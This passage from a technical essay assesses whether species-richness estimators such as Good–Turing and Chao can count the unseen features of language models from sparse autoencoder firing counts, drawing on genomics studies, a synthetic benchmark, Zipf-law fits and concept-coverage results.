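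The forecast for loss-of-function variants, which probably disable a gene, is harder to judge because Zou and colleagues counted only changes to a single letter of DNA, while the UK Biobank figure may also include insertions and deletions. If both counts cover the same kinds of variant, the forecast was wrong by more than a factor of two.

Cancer researchers often have much smaller samples. Masoero, Camerlenghi and colleagues (*More for less*, 2019) compared five methods on mutations from 10,295 patients with 33 types of cancer. For each type, they used 5% of the patients to predict the number of distinct variants in all of them, so $t = 19$, and repeated this with 20 different subsets. Their own Bayesian method, based on the three-parameter beta process, performed about as well as a jackknife and Zou and colleagues' linear programming. The smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator and Ionita-Laza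 and colleagues' model both did poorly.

Smoothed Good–Toulmin's failure is unsurprising. The average cancer type had 312 patients, so a typical starting sample was about 16. This estimator's guarantee extends to a multiple of $\log n$, and the natural logarithm of 16 is 2.8, far below 19. Ionita-Laza and colleagues' model probably failed for a different reason. In simulations, Masoero and colleagues found that it worked on data generated from its own assumptions but not on data with a power-law tail.

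The more successful methods had weaknesses too. Linear programming was sensitive to the cutoff between rare and common variants. The recommended cutoff was 1%, but Masoero and colleagues had to raise it to 20% for the calculation to converge in every case. The jackknife did well here with careful tuning but poorly in Zou and colleagues' test, so a method that works well on one data set may not work well on another.

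*Scaled Process Priors for Bayesian Nonparametric Estimation of the Unseen Genetic Variation* (Camerlenghi, Favaro and colleagues, 2022) tested a harder version of the problem, starting from just ten tumours. For each of the ten cancer types with the most patients, it predicted the number of new variants in the rest of the data set, and repeated the test 1,000 times. A new Bayesian method was the most accurate for all ten types.

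Camerlenghi and colleagues also checked whether the stated uncertainty was realistic. Once its parameters are fixed, the 2019 method predicts a Poisson distribution for the number of new variants, so a forecast of 100,000 has a standard deviation of only 316. The new method predicts a negative binomial distribution, which is wider. If the ten tumours contained 1,000 distinct variants, the standard deviation for the same forecast would be about 3,200. They found that the new method's prediction intervals contained the true number at closer to the stated rate, though the match was still imperfect.

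Masoero and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a change in the activation cutoff. A sequencing machine reads each position in the genome many times and reports a variant only if enough of the readings show it. The first sample averaged 100 readings per position and the later one only 50, with at least 45 needed to report a variant in either. By their formula, a variant that is present would be detected in the later sample only about three-quarters of the time. Their method can allow for this by multiplying each variant's frequency by its chance of detection, and it remained accurate where the jackknife and linear programming did not. A forecast for features would need a similar correction if the cutoff or the number of active latents changed between samples.

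None of these studies tested an estimate of the total, which is harder to check than a prediction about the next sample. *Using somatic variant richness to mine signals from rare variants* reports that the 10,295 tumours in the same cancer data contain 1,788,153 distinct variants, about 92% of which appear only once. From these counts, Good–Turing predicts about 160 new variants in the next tumour, which a researcher could check by sequencing a few more. Chao2 gives a lower bound of more than 9 million unseen variants, even if all the remaining 8% appeared exactly twice. Checking that bound would take a far larger collection of tumours.

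A genome has a limited number of positions, so it can have only a limited number of variants. Zou and colleagues' 7.5 million missense variants would be 12% of all possible ones, so the maximum is about 62 million. We don't know of any comparable limit for features.

### A benchmark with known features

All the features of an artificial model can be known, because its designers choose them. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built one with 16,384 features to compare SAE designs. It generates vectors that resemble a language model's activations and records which features are active in each. The data contains no tokens or text, so each vector counts as one sample.

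To generate a sample, the program first draws a random number $g_i$ for every feature from a bell curve. Feature $i$ fires if $g_i$ exceeds a threshold, set so that the feature fires with the chosen probability $p_i$. The random numbers are correlated, so some features tend to fire together. The program then applies two rules to 10,880 of the features, which are arranged in 128 trees. A feature lower in a tree, such as one for golden retrievers, can fire only if the feature above it, such as one for dogs, also fires. Features directly below the same parent never fire together. The program raises the initial probabilities to compensate for the firings that these rules remove.

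Each active feature gets a random strength $c_i$, and the activation vector is the sum of the features' directions $d_i$, weighted by their strengths, plus a constant $b$:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

The vector has 768 dimensions, so there are about 21 times as many features as dimensions. Firing probabilities fall with rank according to a form of Zipf's law with an exponent of 0.5, from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. A sample has 34 active features on average.

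Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents because real SAEs are also narrower than the number of features in the model. If each latent represents one feature, such an SAE can recover at most a quarter of the true features, and its latents detect even those imperfectly. The best SAE design achieved an average F1 score of about 0.88, where F1 combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's firings that it detects). Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Some of the SAEs' errors occur because a narrow SAE tends to mix several features in one latent.

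These errors affect firing counts directly. If a feature fires with probability $p$, the latent that tracks it fires with probability

$$p \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

Suppose a feature fires once in a million samples, and its latent detects every firing but also fires by mistake once in 100,000 samples. The latent then fires 11 times as often as the feature. Even a very low rate of mistakes could therefore remove many rare features from $f_1$ and $f_2$. Low recall instead makes features look rarer than they are.

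The standard benchmark is a poor test of the estimators because none of its features is very rare. Even if all 16,384 fired at the minimum rate of once in 2,000 samples, we would expect fewer than one to remain unseen after 20,000 samples. In a million samples, every feature should fire about 500 times or more, so a latent that fires only once or twice must either be an artefact or miss nearly all of its feature's firings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found latents that seemed dead but still fired occasionally, especially when they allowed few active latents per sample, and these would inflate the Chao2 estimate.

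### How a trial would work

A useful test must include features too rare to appear in the sample. The software lets users change both the number of features and their firing probabilities. We could choose a million features with $p_i = 1/i$, so that the most common fires on every sample and the rarest fires on one in a million on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated about 7,000 samples per second with a million features, so generating a million samples would take less than three minutes.

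The trial should begin without an SAE, by applying the estimators to the program's record of which features fired. This is the finite population from the previous section, so Chao2 should account for about 17% of the unseen features after 10,000 samples and 88% after a million. As long as each feature keeps its chosen firing probability, which we can check with a long run, correlations and hierarchy should affect only the margin of error. Repeating the test many times would show how much they change it. We could test Good–Turing and the longer forecasts in the same runs by generating more samples and counting the new features.

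The next stage is to train an SAE on the activations and count how often its latents fire on new samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train theirs on 200 million samples. Generating that many with a million features would take about eight hours. The rarest feature would fire about 200 times during training, and the SAE might well never learn it. Firing counts can only help estimate how many of the SAE's own latents have not yet fired, so the estimate should be compared with the number of latents that fire in a much longer test.

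To estimate how many features the SAE has missed, we would train several from different random starts and treat each one as a sample of features. Suppose five SAEs trained on the standard benchmark each recover 4,000 of its 16,384 features. If they all recover the same 4,000, Chao2 gives a total of 4,000. If instead they share the 3,000 most common features and each finds another 1,000 at random from the rest, about 7,300 features appear in at least one SAE. The expected numbers of features found by exactly one and exactly two SAEs are then $f_1 = 3{,}665$ and $f_2 = 592$, and Chao2 gives the correct total of 16,384. Real SAEs presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and we would use the trial to find out where.

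Knowing the true features would also help explain any error in the estimate. We could compare each latent's direction with the true directions to identify duplicates, mixtures of features and latents that match nothing. We could then remove one kind at a time and recalculate $f_1$ and $f_2$ to see which kind contributes most to the error.

The person calculating the estimates should not know the true number of features. Small changes to the activation cutoff can change the Chao2 estimate a lot, and changes to the rule for matching latents from different SAEs might too, so someone who knew the answer could easily choose settings that happen to produce it. A colleague could set the number of features and the shape of the tail, then reveal them once the estimates were final.

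Nobody appears to have published such a trial. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use their benchmark to compare SAEs and do not estimate the number of features from firing counts. The generator draws every sample independently, so to imitate documents the trial would need an extra step that keeps some features active over a run of samples.

Making the artificial features realistic is harder. Crowding is fairly easy to imitate, since the overlap between random directions grows only with the square root of $\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their 16,384 features in 768 dimensions overlap about as much as a billion would in a small language model with around 2,000 dimensions. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has, or how strongly its features are correlated. The estimates depend most on how often the rarest features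 fire, so the trial would have to cover a range of possible frequency distributions for those features. Firing frequencies from real SAEs could help narrow that range.

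## Firing frequencies measured in real dictionaries

A realistic simulation needs realistic firing frequencies. Since 2023 several researchers have published measurements from real dictionaries, mostly to judge the quality of an autoencoder, and the results roughly agree. A few latents fire on a large share of tokens, frequency then falls approximately in inverse proportion to rank, and the rarest latents fire even less often than this pattern predicts. Estimates of the number of unseen features depend on those rarest latents, whose frequencies reflect both the model's features and how researchers trained the dictionary.

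### The first histograms

Bricken and colleagues plotted a histogram of firing frequencies for each of their dictionaries. They used the histograms during development to check quickly how many features a dictionary had recovered and how rare the rarest were. Many histograms had two clusters, like those described earlier at about 1 token in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. In small experiments the clusters were often completely separate, but in wide dictionaries trained with a strong sparsity penalty they overlapped. Bricken and colleagues could still separate them by also looking at each latent's bias and at how well its encoder and decoder directions matched.

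Most singletons would come from the rarer cluster. In a test on 10 million tokens, a latent in the more common cluster fires about 100 times, while one in the rarer cluster fires once on average. Since the latents in the rarer cluster are about equally rare, Chao1 would give a good estimate of how many had not fired. But if the whole cluster is an artefact of training, as Bricken and colleagues believe, none of its latents is a feature of the model.

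Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and reported the results in a comment published with the paper. More than half of his latents formed a rare cluster, with frequencies below 1 in 10,000. Almost all of them had nearly the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together. This closely resembles Eriksson's cave, where an expedition finds either every species or none. A sample without such an input would include few firings from these latents, while a sample with exactly one would gain a huge number of singletons. Nanda found the same direction when he trained from different random starts, which suggested to him that it was a real property of the model. Even if he is right, a large group of latents that detect one direction is better evidence for one feature than for thousands.

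### Fits to Zipf's law

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, sorted the latents of openly available autoencoders by frequency and fitted a curve of the form

$$p_i \propto \frac{1}{(i+b)^a}$$

For autoencoders trained on GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019, he found $a \approx 1.0$ and $b \approx 6.8$. The shift $b$ flattens the curve for the most common latents. English words follow a similar curve, for which he gives $a = 1$ and $b = 2.7$. The fit had an $R^2$ (the share of variation a curve accounts for) of 0.982 overall and 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000.

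Beyond rank 20,000, latents fired noticeably less often than the curve predicts. Ayonrinde suggests that these latents are underused. A latent that rarely fires gets few training updates, so it stays less useful than the others and fires even less often, until it dies. He calls a latent "dying" if it is among the quarter of latents that fire least often and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts.

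He also plotted the latents' frequencies at the start of the autoencoder's training. They followed a Zipf curve up to about rank 3,000, compared with about rank 24,000 after training. The autoencoder had not yet learned any features at the start, so some of the resemblance to Zipf's law must have a cause other than learned features.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted straight lines to log frequency against log rank for three TopK autoencoders with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents. They trained these on Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. The exponents ranged from 1.00 to 1.20, and again the rarest latents fell well below the line. Part of that drop may be due to the small sample of 100,000 tokens. If the tokens came in full passages of 512, there were only about 200 passages, and a latent for an uncommon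 subject could easily have fired in none of them.

*Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) fits the same kind of curve to an autoencoder for images, counting the images in which each latent is active. On seven datasets, including birds, cars and food, the exponents ranged from 1.20 to 2.32. Because the exponents are above 1, the paper concludes that these "visual words" are more heavy-tailed than language, which is true in the sense that a few latents account for more of the activity. But a higher exponent also means that frequency falls faster with rank, so for counting unseen species the tail is lighter than that of language. The tail index $\sigma = 1/a$ would be between 0.43 and 0.83, and new latents would appear more slowly than new words do.

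| Study | Model | Exponent $a$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayonrinde | GPT-2 | about 1.0 | 0.982 (0.996 for ranks 100–20,000) |
| Peter and Søgaard | Gemma-2-2b | 1.00 to 1.20 | 0.868 to 0.887 |
| *Visual Words Meet BM25* | Image model | 1.20 to 2.32 | 0.917 to 0.973 |

Zipf's law has since become a common assumption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use it by default for the artificial features in their benchmark, citing Ayonrinde among their reasons, although their software also allows uniform, constant and linearly declining frequencies. Because the law is built into the benchmark's default settings, results on the benchmark can't be further evidence for it.

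### Why a high $R^2$ is weak evidence

These studies judge their fits by $R^2$, which is a lenient test for a rank plot. Sorting guarantees that frequency falls with rank, so any smooth decreasing curve will match to some extent. $R^2$ also depends on the scale. On raw frequencies, in a dictionary that follows Ayonrinde's curve, the 100 most common latents account for over 90% of the variation. Taking logarithms gives every latent equal weight, but a poor fit to the rare ones is still hard to see on the plot. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, those beyond rank 20,000 make up 39% of the total but occupy only about 5% of a logarithmic rank axis.

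A population that does not follow a power law can also give a high $R^2$. Suppose that firing frequencies are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. By the author's calculation, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of rank and frequency then has an $R^2$ of about 0.82 over all ranks, and about 0.96 over ranks 100 to 20,000 out of 32,768. These values do not depend on how widely the frequencies are spread. A lognormal population could therefore produce an $R^2$ as high as most of those in the table, though not as high as Ayonrinde's 0.996.

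The two laws imply very different numbers of rare features. Under Zipf's law with $a = 1$, each tenfold range of frequencies contains about ten times as many features as the range above it. Under a lognormal distribution, the number of features per tenfold range peaks at a typical frequency and falls at lower frequencies.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman proposed a more demanding method in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009). It fits the distribution of the values themselves by maximum likelihood, meaning that it chooses the exponent that makes the observed values most probable. Real data usually follow a power law only above some minimum value, so the method also has to choose a cutoff. It tries many cutoffs, fits the exponent for each, and keeps the one where the fitted distribution is closest to the data. In terms of the rank exponent used here, if $m$ latents have frequencies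 above a cutoff $p_{\text{cut}}$, the estimate is

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln\frac{p_i}{p_{\text{cut}}}$$

Clauset and colleagues next check whether the fitted power law is plausible. They generate many artificial data sets from it, fit each in the same way, and count how often the artificial data lie further from their own fit than the real data lie from theirs. They reject the power law if this happens in fewer than about 10% of cases. Finally, they compare its likelihood with that of alternatives such as the lognormal, because several laws may pass the plausibility check.

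This method would describe the common latents better. With 20,000 latents above the cutoff, an estimated exponent of 1 would have a standard error of only 0.007. But the cutoff excludes the rare latents. In Ayonrinde's data it would probably fall near rank 20,000, where the shortfall begins. Even a power law that passed every test would describe only the latents above the cutoff, and estimating the number of unseen features requires knowing the distribution of firing frequencies far below it.

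A good fit also doesn't explain why the law holds. Ayonrinde suggests that features, like words, become more useful the more they are used. Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013), in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, show that the law can arise without such a process. They simulated 200 on-off units that are independent except that one hidden variable affects them all, then ranked the patterns of activity across the units by frequency. For ranks 100 to 1,000, the slope was −1.012, very close to the −1 of Zipf's law. Their result concerns whole patterns, not single units, so it doesn't directly explain the frequencies of latents. But it is a good reason not to infer much about a population from a slope near −1.

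### Training decides which features get a latent

Even if researchers measured every latent's frequency perfectly and found the right law for them, that law would describe only the latents of one dictionary. Those latents are a biased sample of the model's features, because common features are much more likely to get a latent than rare ones. The training procedure affects how rare a feature can be and still get one.

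Bricken and colleagues replaced dead latents during training. At four points in the first tenth of training, they looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors at 8,192 per step. They reset each of these latents to match an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. At each check, a latent that fires once in a billion vectors has a 90% chance of being reset, even if it represents a real feature, while one that fires once in 10 million vectors is almost always kept. Bricken and colleagues also found that more of the latents in the rare cluster die as training continues, so the shape of the histogram depends on when training stops.

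Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that dead latents result from the optimization itself and not just from a lack of varied data. A latent whose input to the ReLU stays negative outputs zero and gets no training signal, so it stays dead. They tested this on artificial data with 1,024 known directions, 16 of them active at a time. When the directions were independent, all the autoencoder designs worked reasonably well. When the directions were highly similar, TopK autoencoders lost over 95% of their latents at typical sparsity levels, while the paper's new design lost about 41%. The number of live latents therefore varied widely even though the number of true features stayed the same.

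Theory also predicts that common features come first. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model's activations are exact sums of a few features at a time. They prove that a well-trained dictionary of width $m$ recovers feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge K \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where features are in order of frequency and $K$ is a constant that does not depend on the width. The sum on the right is the combined frequency of all the features too rare to be among the top $m$. If $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, the sum is proportional to $1/m$, so the theorem guarantees roughly the $\sqrt m$ most common features. For a dictionary with a million latents this is about a thousand, up to a constant factor. Their simulated dictionaries recovered a much larger share, so the guarantee is quite conservative. It is weaker still under Ayonrinde's exponent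 of 1. If the model has 100 times as many features as the dictionary has latents, the sum is larger than the frequency of even the most common feature, and the theorem guarantees little or nothing.

Even when a feature gets latents, they may not fire as often as it does. Some features may be continuous, like the times of the week mentioned earlier, and a dictionary can cover such a feature with several latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) calculates how best to divide latents among features of this kind. If a feature's error with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, feature $i$ should get a number of latents proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$, and features beyond some rank should get none. With $\beta = 1$, a feature 100 times as common as another gets 10 times as many latents. If these share its firings equally, each fires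 only 10 times as often as a latent for the rarer feature. By the paper's calculation, an exponent of 1.25 among the features would then appear as 1.67 among the latents.

Real autoencoders may favour common features even more strongly. *Position* (2025) reports an experiment on artificial clusters in which the $i$-th most common cluster had a frequency $p_i$ proportional to $1/i^2$. Each cluster's share of the dictionary grew as $p_i^{1.256}$, so a cluster ten times as common received a share about 18 times as large. Only the most common clusters were well represented.

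Researchers also choose some of the frequencies directly. In a TopK autoencoder the firing frequencies must add up to $k$, so raising $k$ raises the whole curve. Peter and Søgaard increased $k$ from 64 to 256 between their narrowest and widest dictionaries. If both followed a curve with Ayonrinde's $a$ and $b$, a latent at any given rank would fire about 3.4 times as often in the wider one, although the model is the same. Ayonrinde's Feature Choice design fixes in advance the number of tokens in each batch on which each latent fires, following a Zipf curve. He reports that this recovers more of the model's performance than giving every latent the same number, which is some evidence that real features have unequal frequencies. The design also leaves no dead latents. But the frequencies measured during training are the ones he chose, so singletons would provide no information about the model.

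### A dictionary with no singletons

The effect on Chao1 is easiest to see in a large dictionary. Suppose one has 12 million live latents, like the widest dictionary for Sonnet, and each latent fires on average at least once every 12 million tokens. In a sample of a billion tokens, even the rarest would fire about 83 times on average. If firings are independent, the chance that it fires exactly once is $83e^{-83}$, or less than 1 in $10^{34}$. We would expect no latent to fire exactly once or twice, so the bias-corrected Chao1 estimate of unseen latents would be zero.

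Clustering of firings within documents has little effect on this. Suppose firings come in bursts of ten, with each burst in a different document, and we count documents instead of firings. The rarest latents then appear in about eight documents on average. Even if all 12 million latents were that rare, only about 2,900 would remain unseen, and Chao2 would estimate that number correctly.

Shorter samples give the impression that the estimate is approaching the truth. The author calculated the following figures for 12 million latents with $p_i = 1/i$ and independent firings:

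| Tokens | Latents seen | Total (Chao1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 3.3 million | 7.7 million |
| 12 million | 10.2 million | 11.8 million |
| 120 million | 12.0 million | 12.0 million |
| 1 billion | 12.0 million | 12.0 million |

When Chao1 keeps rising with the sample, as it does under an endless power law, we know that it is too low. Here it levels off at 12 million, which is the right number of live latents but could be far below the number of features in the model. The table would be the same whether the model had 12 million features or 1.3 billion, because a feature without a latent never adds to any count.

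The singletons are therefore missing because of which features got latents. If training had added another million latents for features that fire once in a billion tokens, the same sample would contain about 368,000 singletons, and Chao1 would estimate about 368,000 unseen latents instead of zero, even though the model would be the same.

### How many active features a billion would need

Perhaps we can learn about the missing features from the common latents. If features follow Ayonrinde's curve and the dictionary cuts it off, we could extend the curve past the last latent. Each extra feature adds its frequency to the average number active on a token, so if we knew the largest number of features that can be active at once, we could work out where the curve has to end.

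No published estimate seems to do this, so the calculation here is the author's own arithmetic. Take a dictionary with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active on each token, and let the frequencies follow $p_i = C/(i+6.8)$. They must add up to 32:

$$C\sum_{i=1}^{32{,}768}\frac{1}{i+6.8} \approx 8.41\,C = 32$$

so $C \approx 3.8$. Extending the curve to a billion features adds

$$C \ln\frac{10^9}{32{,}775} \approx 3.8 \times 10.3 \approx 39$$

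active features per token. The model would have about 30,000 times as many features as the dictionary has latents, but only 71 active on an average token instead of 32. The rarest would fire about once in 260 million tokens.

Each further tenfold increase in the total number of features adds just under 9 active features per token on average. A limit on the number of active features therefore limits the total only very loosely. If an average token could have at most 100 active features, the curve could extend to about 2 trillion features. Misjudging that limit by 10 active features would change the total by a factor of 14.

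The result also depends heavily on the exponent. Keeping the same shift, width and 32 active latents gives:

| Exponent $a$ | Active features added by extending to a billion | Added by an endless list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 102 | No limit |
| 1.0 | 39 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 16 | 24 |

With an exponent of 1.1, which is within the range Peter and Søgaard measured, an infinite number of features would add only 24 active ones per token. A limit of 60 active features per token would then not limit the total number of features.

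We also don't know how many features are active on a token. The researchers chose the 32 in this example before training, and the part of each activation vector that an autoencoder leaves unexplained may contain other active features. Knowing the size of the activation vector doesn't help much either. Peng and colleagues note that, for a fixed number of active features, randomly chosen directions remain distinguishable with high probability if the vector's size grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of directions. A modest increase in size can therefore allow far more features.

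### Published applications

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no paper that applies a Good–Turing or Chao estimator to the latents of an autoencoder. The search did not cover blogs and forums, where much interpretability research first appears, so someone may have tried it informally. The closest statistical work is by Ayed and colleagues, whose estimator suits tokens that activate several latents at once. In interpretability, Bricken and colleagues used similar reasoning without a formula. They kept finding rarer features in wider dictionaries and concluded that they had not found them all.

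The published curves also don't supply the counts that the estimators need. Under the curve for 32,768 latents, even the rarest latent would fire about once in 8,600 tokens. In the 100 million tokens that Ayonrinde suggests for measuring frequencies, it would fire more than 11,000 times. To be a singleton, firing exactly once in that sample, a latent would have to fire thousands of times less often than the curve predicts. An estimate from such a sample would therefore depend entirely on nearly dead latents.

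## How concept coverage grows with dictionary size

Common features get latents first, so a trained dictionary's firing counts provide little information about the features it lacks. Another approach is to list concepts the model clearly represents and check which have a latent. Templeton and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet at three dictionary widths. Their results show roughly how rare a concept can be and still get a latent.

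### The completeness study

To test a concept, the researchers gave Sonnet a short prompt naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token. They had Sonnet write an explanation of what each of the five most active latents fires on. A human rater then judged whether any explanation identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. An explanation that the latent fires on mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would not count, but one with "especially" instead of "such as" would just barely count. This method can miss a latent for the concept if it is not among the five most active or if Sonnet describes it badly.

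Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the widest dictionary.

They then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names with few other meanings, ranging from common to very rare. To measure how common each name is, they searched for it, with a space on either side, in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. This overcounts a few concepts, such as the element lead.

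The more often a concept appeared in the text, the more likely it was to have a latent, and wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of inclusion was similar across the four categories. In each dictionary it was slightly below one over the number of live latents, which the last column gives:

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents | One over live latents |
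|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | once in 1.03 million tokens |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | once in 11.7 million tokens |

When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly overlapped. The curves are S-shaped on a logarithmic scale, so the threshold is not sharp, and some concepts below it have a latent while some above it do not. A concept that appears once in a million tokens is about as likely to have a latent in the narrowest dictionary as a concept that appears once in 11 million tokens is in the widest.

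### A detection limit, not a total

Templeton and colleagues infer from this pattern that a dictionary would need around a billion live latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is about 85 times as many as their widest dictionary has, and their three dictionaries cover only an 11-fold range.

Even if the pattern continues that far, we can't infer from it how many concepts are that rare. Like the firing counts, the curves could be the same whether the model had 20 million features or a billion, as long as the 12 million most common were the same.

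The threshold gives some information about how feature frequencies are distributed, if each live latent represents one feature and the most common features get latents first. A dictionary with $M$ live latents then contains the $M$ most common features. If the rarest of these appears about once in $M$ tokens, a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, which is Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. Templeton and colleagues suggest this connection in a footnote and call it speculative. Under this law, about a billion features would appear at least once in a billion tokens, and about 100 billion at least once in 100 billion. The total number of features depends on where the law stops holding, and the study has no data on that.

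These frequencies count mentions of a name. The latents probably fire more often than that, because a latent for a place or person can also respond to descriptions, related words and other languages. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. We therefore can't put the threshold directly into a formula that needs firing frequencies.

If a list of concepts were a random sample of the model's features, its coverage could give a total more directly. With 12 million features found and 60% of the list covered, the total would be 20 million. This is the two-dictionary calculation with the list in place of the second dictionary. But London boroughs are probably much better known than the subject of a typical feature, so 20 million is likely to be far too low. A list of San Francisco coffee shops might match almost no latents and give an enormous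 total. The model could also represent a borough by combining broader features, as with New York City, and then the list would include concepts that are not features.

### How much text a wider dictionary needs

The amount of training data could also explain why the three curves overlap. Suppose a feature has to appear in the training data some fixed number of times for an autoencoder to learn it. Templeton and colleagues point out that the data needed to learn $N$ features would then grow in proportion to $N$. Under the same assumption, training each wider dictionary on proportionally more text would make the rarest concept it could learn proportionally rarer, whether or not features follow Zipf's law. They chose the length of the widest dictionary's training run from a trend in which the best number of steps grows with the computing budget, though somewhat more slowly than the best number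 of latents. The study therefore can't separate the effect of width from the effect of data.

It also can't separate rarity in the dictionaries' training text from rarity in Sonnet's, because the two were very similar. If a concept has no latent, the concept may have appeared too rarely in the dictionary's training text, or Sonnet may never have formed a feature for it. A wider dictionary would help only in the first case.

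Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with $n$ latents on OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. They found that the number of tokens needed for the error to stop improving grew only as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. They note that this can't continue forever, since the amount of training per latent would shrink towards zero.

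To vary the number of distinct activations separately from the total number of training examples, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, stored activations from Meta's open model Llama-3.1 8B and trained autoencoders on them for up to 128 passes. With 1.28 billion training examples in total, a dictionary of about 16,000 latents needed 20 to 40 million distinct activations to come within half a percentage point of the best explained variance. This requirement doubled each time the dictionary width doubled, reaching 160 to 320 million for about 128,000 latents.

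That is roughly 1,200 to 2,400 distinct activations per latent. At the same ratio, a billion latents would need 1.2 to 2.4 trillion distinct activations, which would take up at least 10 petabytes of storage for a model of this size. This estimate is only a rough guide, because it extends a trend measured over an eightfold range by a further factor of more than 7,000.

The requirement may also be too low for rare features. Koriagin and colleagues note that if activations were independent, a set of $U$ activations would miss a feature with frequency $p$ with probability $(1-p)^U$, and repeating the set wouldn't add the feature. With 160 million activations, the chance of missing a feature is 20% if it fires once in 100 million tokens and 85% if it fires once in a billion. Explained variance hardly changes when such features are missing, so it can level off long before a dictionary has learned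 them.

### When common features take most of the latents

A wider dictionary might also spend its extra latents on features it already has. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* works out when this would happen. Its model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular directions. Neither is strictly true of real dictionaries, but together they make the total loss a simple sum:

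$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$, $n_i$ is the number of latents it gets, $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature when it is active, and $N$ is the total number of latents. Training the autoencoder amounts to dividing the latents among the features to minimize total loss.

In the simplest case, every feature is either on or off, and one latent captures it completely. The best plan is to give one latent to each of the $N$ most common features. If $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^a$ with $a$ above 1, the loss that more latents could still remove comes from all the features beyond rank $N$:

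$$\sum_{i>N} \frac{1}{i^a} \approx \frac{N^{-(a-1)}}{a-1}$$

The removable loss therefore falls as $N^{-(a-1)}$, and the number of features found is simply $N$.

Some features need more than one dimension, and for these, extra latents can keep reducing the loss. When the paper's authors trained autoencoders on points around a circle, the latents divided the circle into arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of them. Suppose that every feature's loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$. An extra latent on feature $i$ then reduces the total by an amount proportional to $p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. In the best division this gain is the same for every feature, which leads to the allocation rule from the previous section:

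$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-a/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is above $a-1$, the exponent $a/(1+\beta)$ is below 1. Rare features then get enough of the latents for the number of features found to keep growing in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is below $a-1$, the most common features take a fixed share of the latents, however many there are. The last feature to get a latent has a rank $D$ at which $N D^{-a/(1+\beta)}$ is about 1, so the number of features found is

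$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/a}$$

For example, with $a = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary with a thousand times as many latents finds only about 160 times as many features. The loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$, mostly because the dictionary represents common features more precisely.

A single feature can cause this. In one simulation with $a = 1.5$, only the most common feature could use more than one latent, and 100 million latents found just 3 million features. The other 97% of the latents went to that one feature. By the author's calculation, this is close to the worst case for one such feature at this width, which is about 2.9 million features found when $\beta$ is near 0.05. With a smaller $\beta$, the extra latents reduce the loss too little to be worth having, and with a larger one, their benefit runs out sooner.

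The paper does not settle whether real autoencoders behave like this, because neither exponent is known. In its experiments on artificial features, $\beta$ depended on the shape of the features. On hollow spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions, the loss kept falling slowly up to at least 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature can vary in strength, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. The paper describes this second case as more realistic, and as probably the strongest argument that the problem does not arise in practice.

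Evidence from real dictionaries is mixed on whether thousands of latents can share one low-dimensional feature. If they did, many of them should point in almost the same direction. In Gemma Scope, a set of open autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, few latents have such close neighbours. In one of these dictionaries, the nearest neighbours of the most extreme cases were all dead latents. A dictionary for Inception-v1, an image model, has many more latents with close neighbours, but they may just be duplicates.

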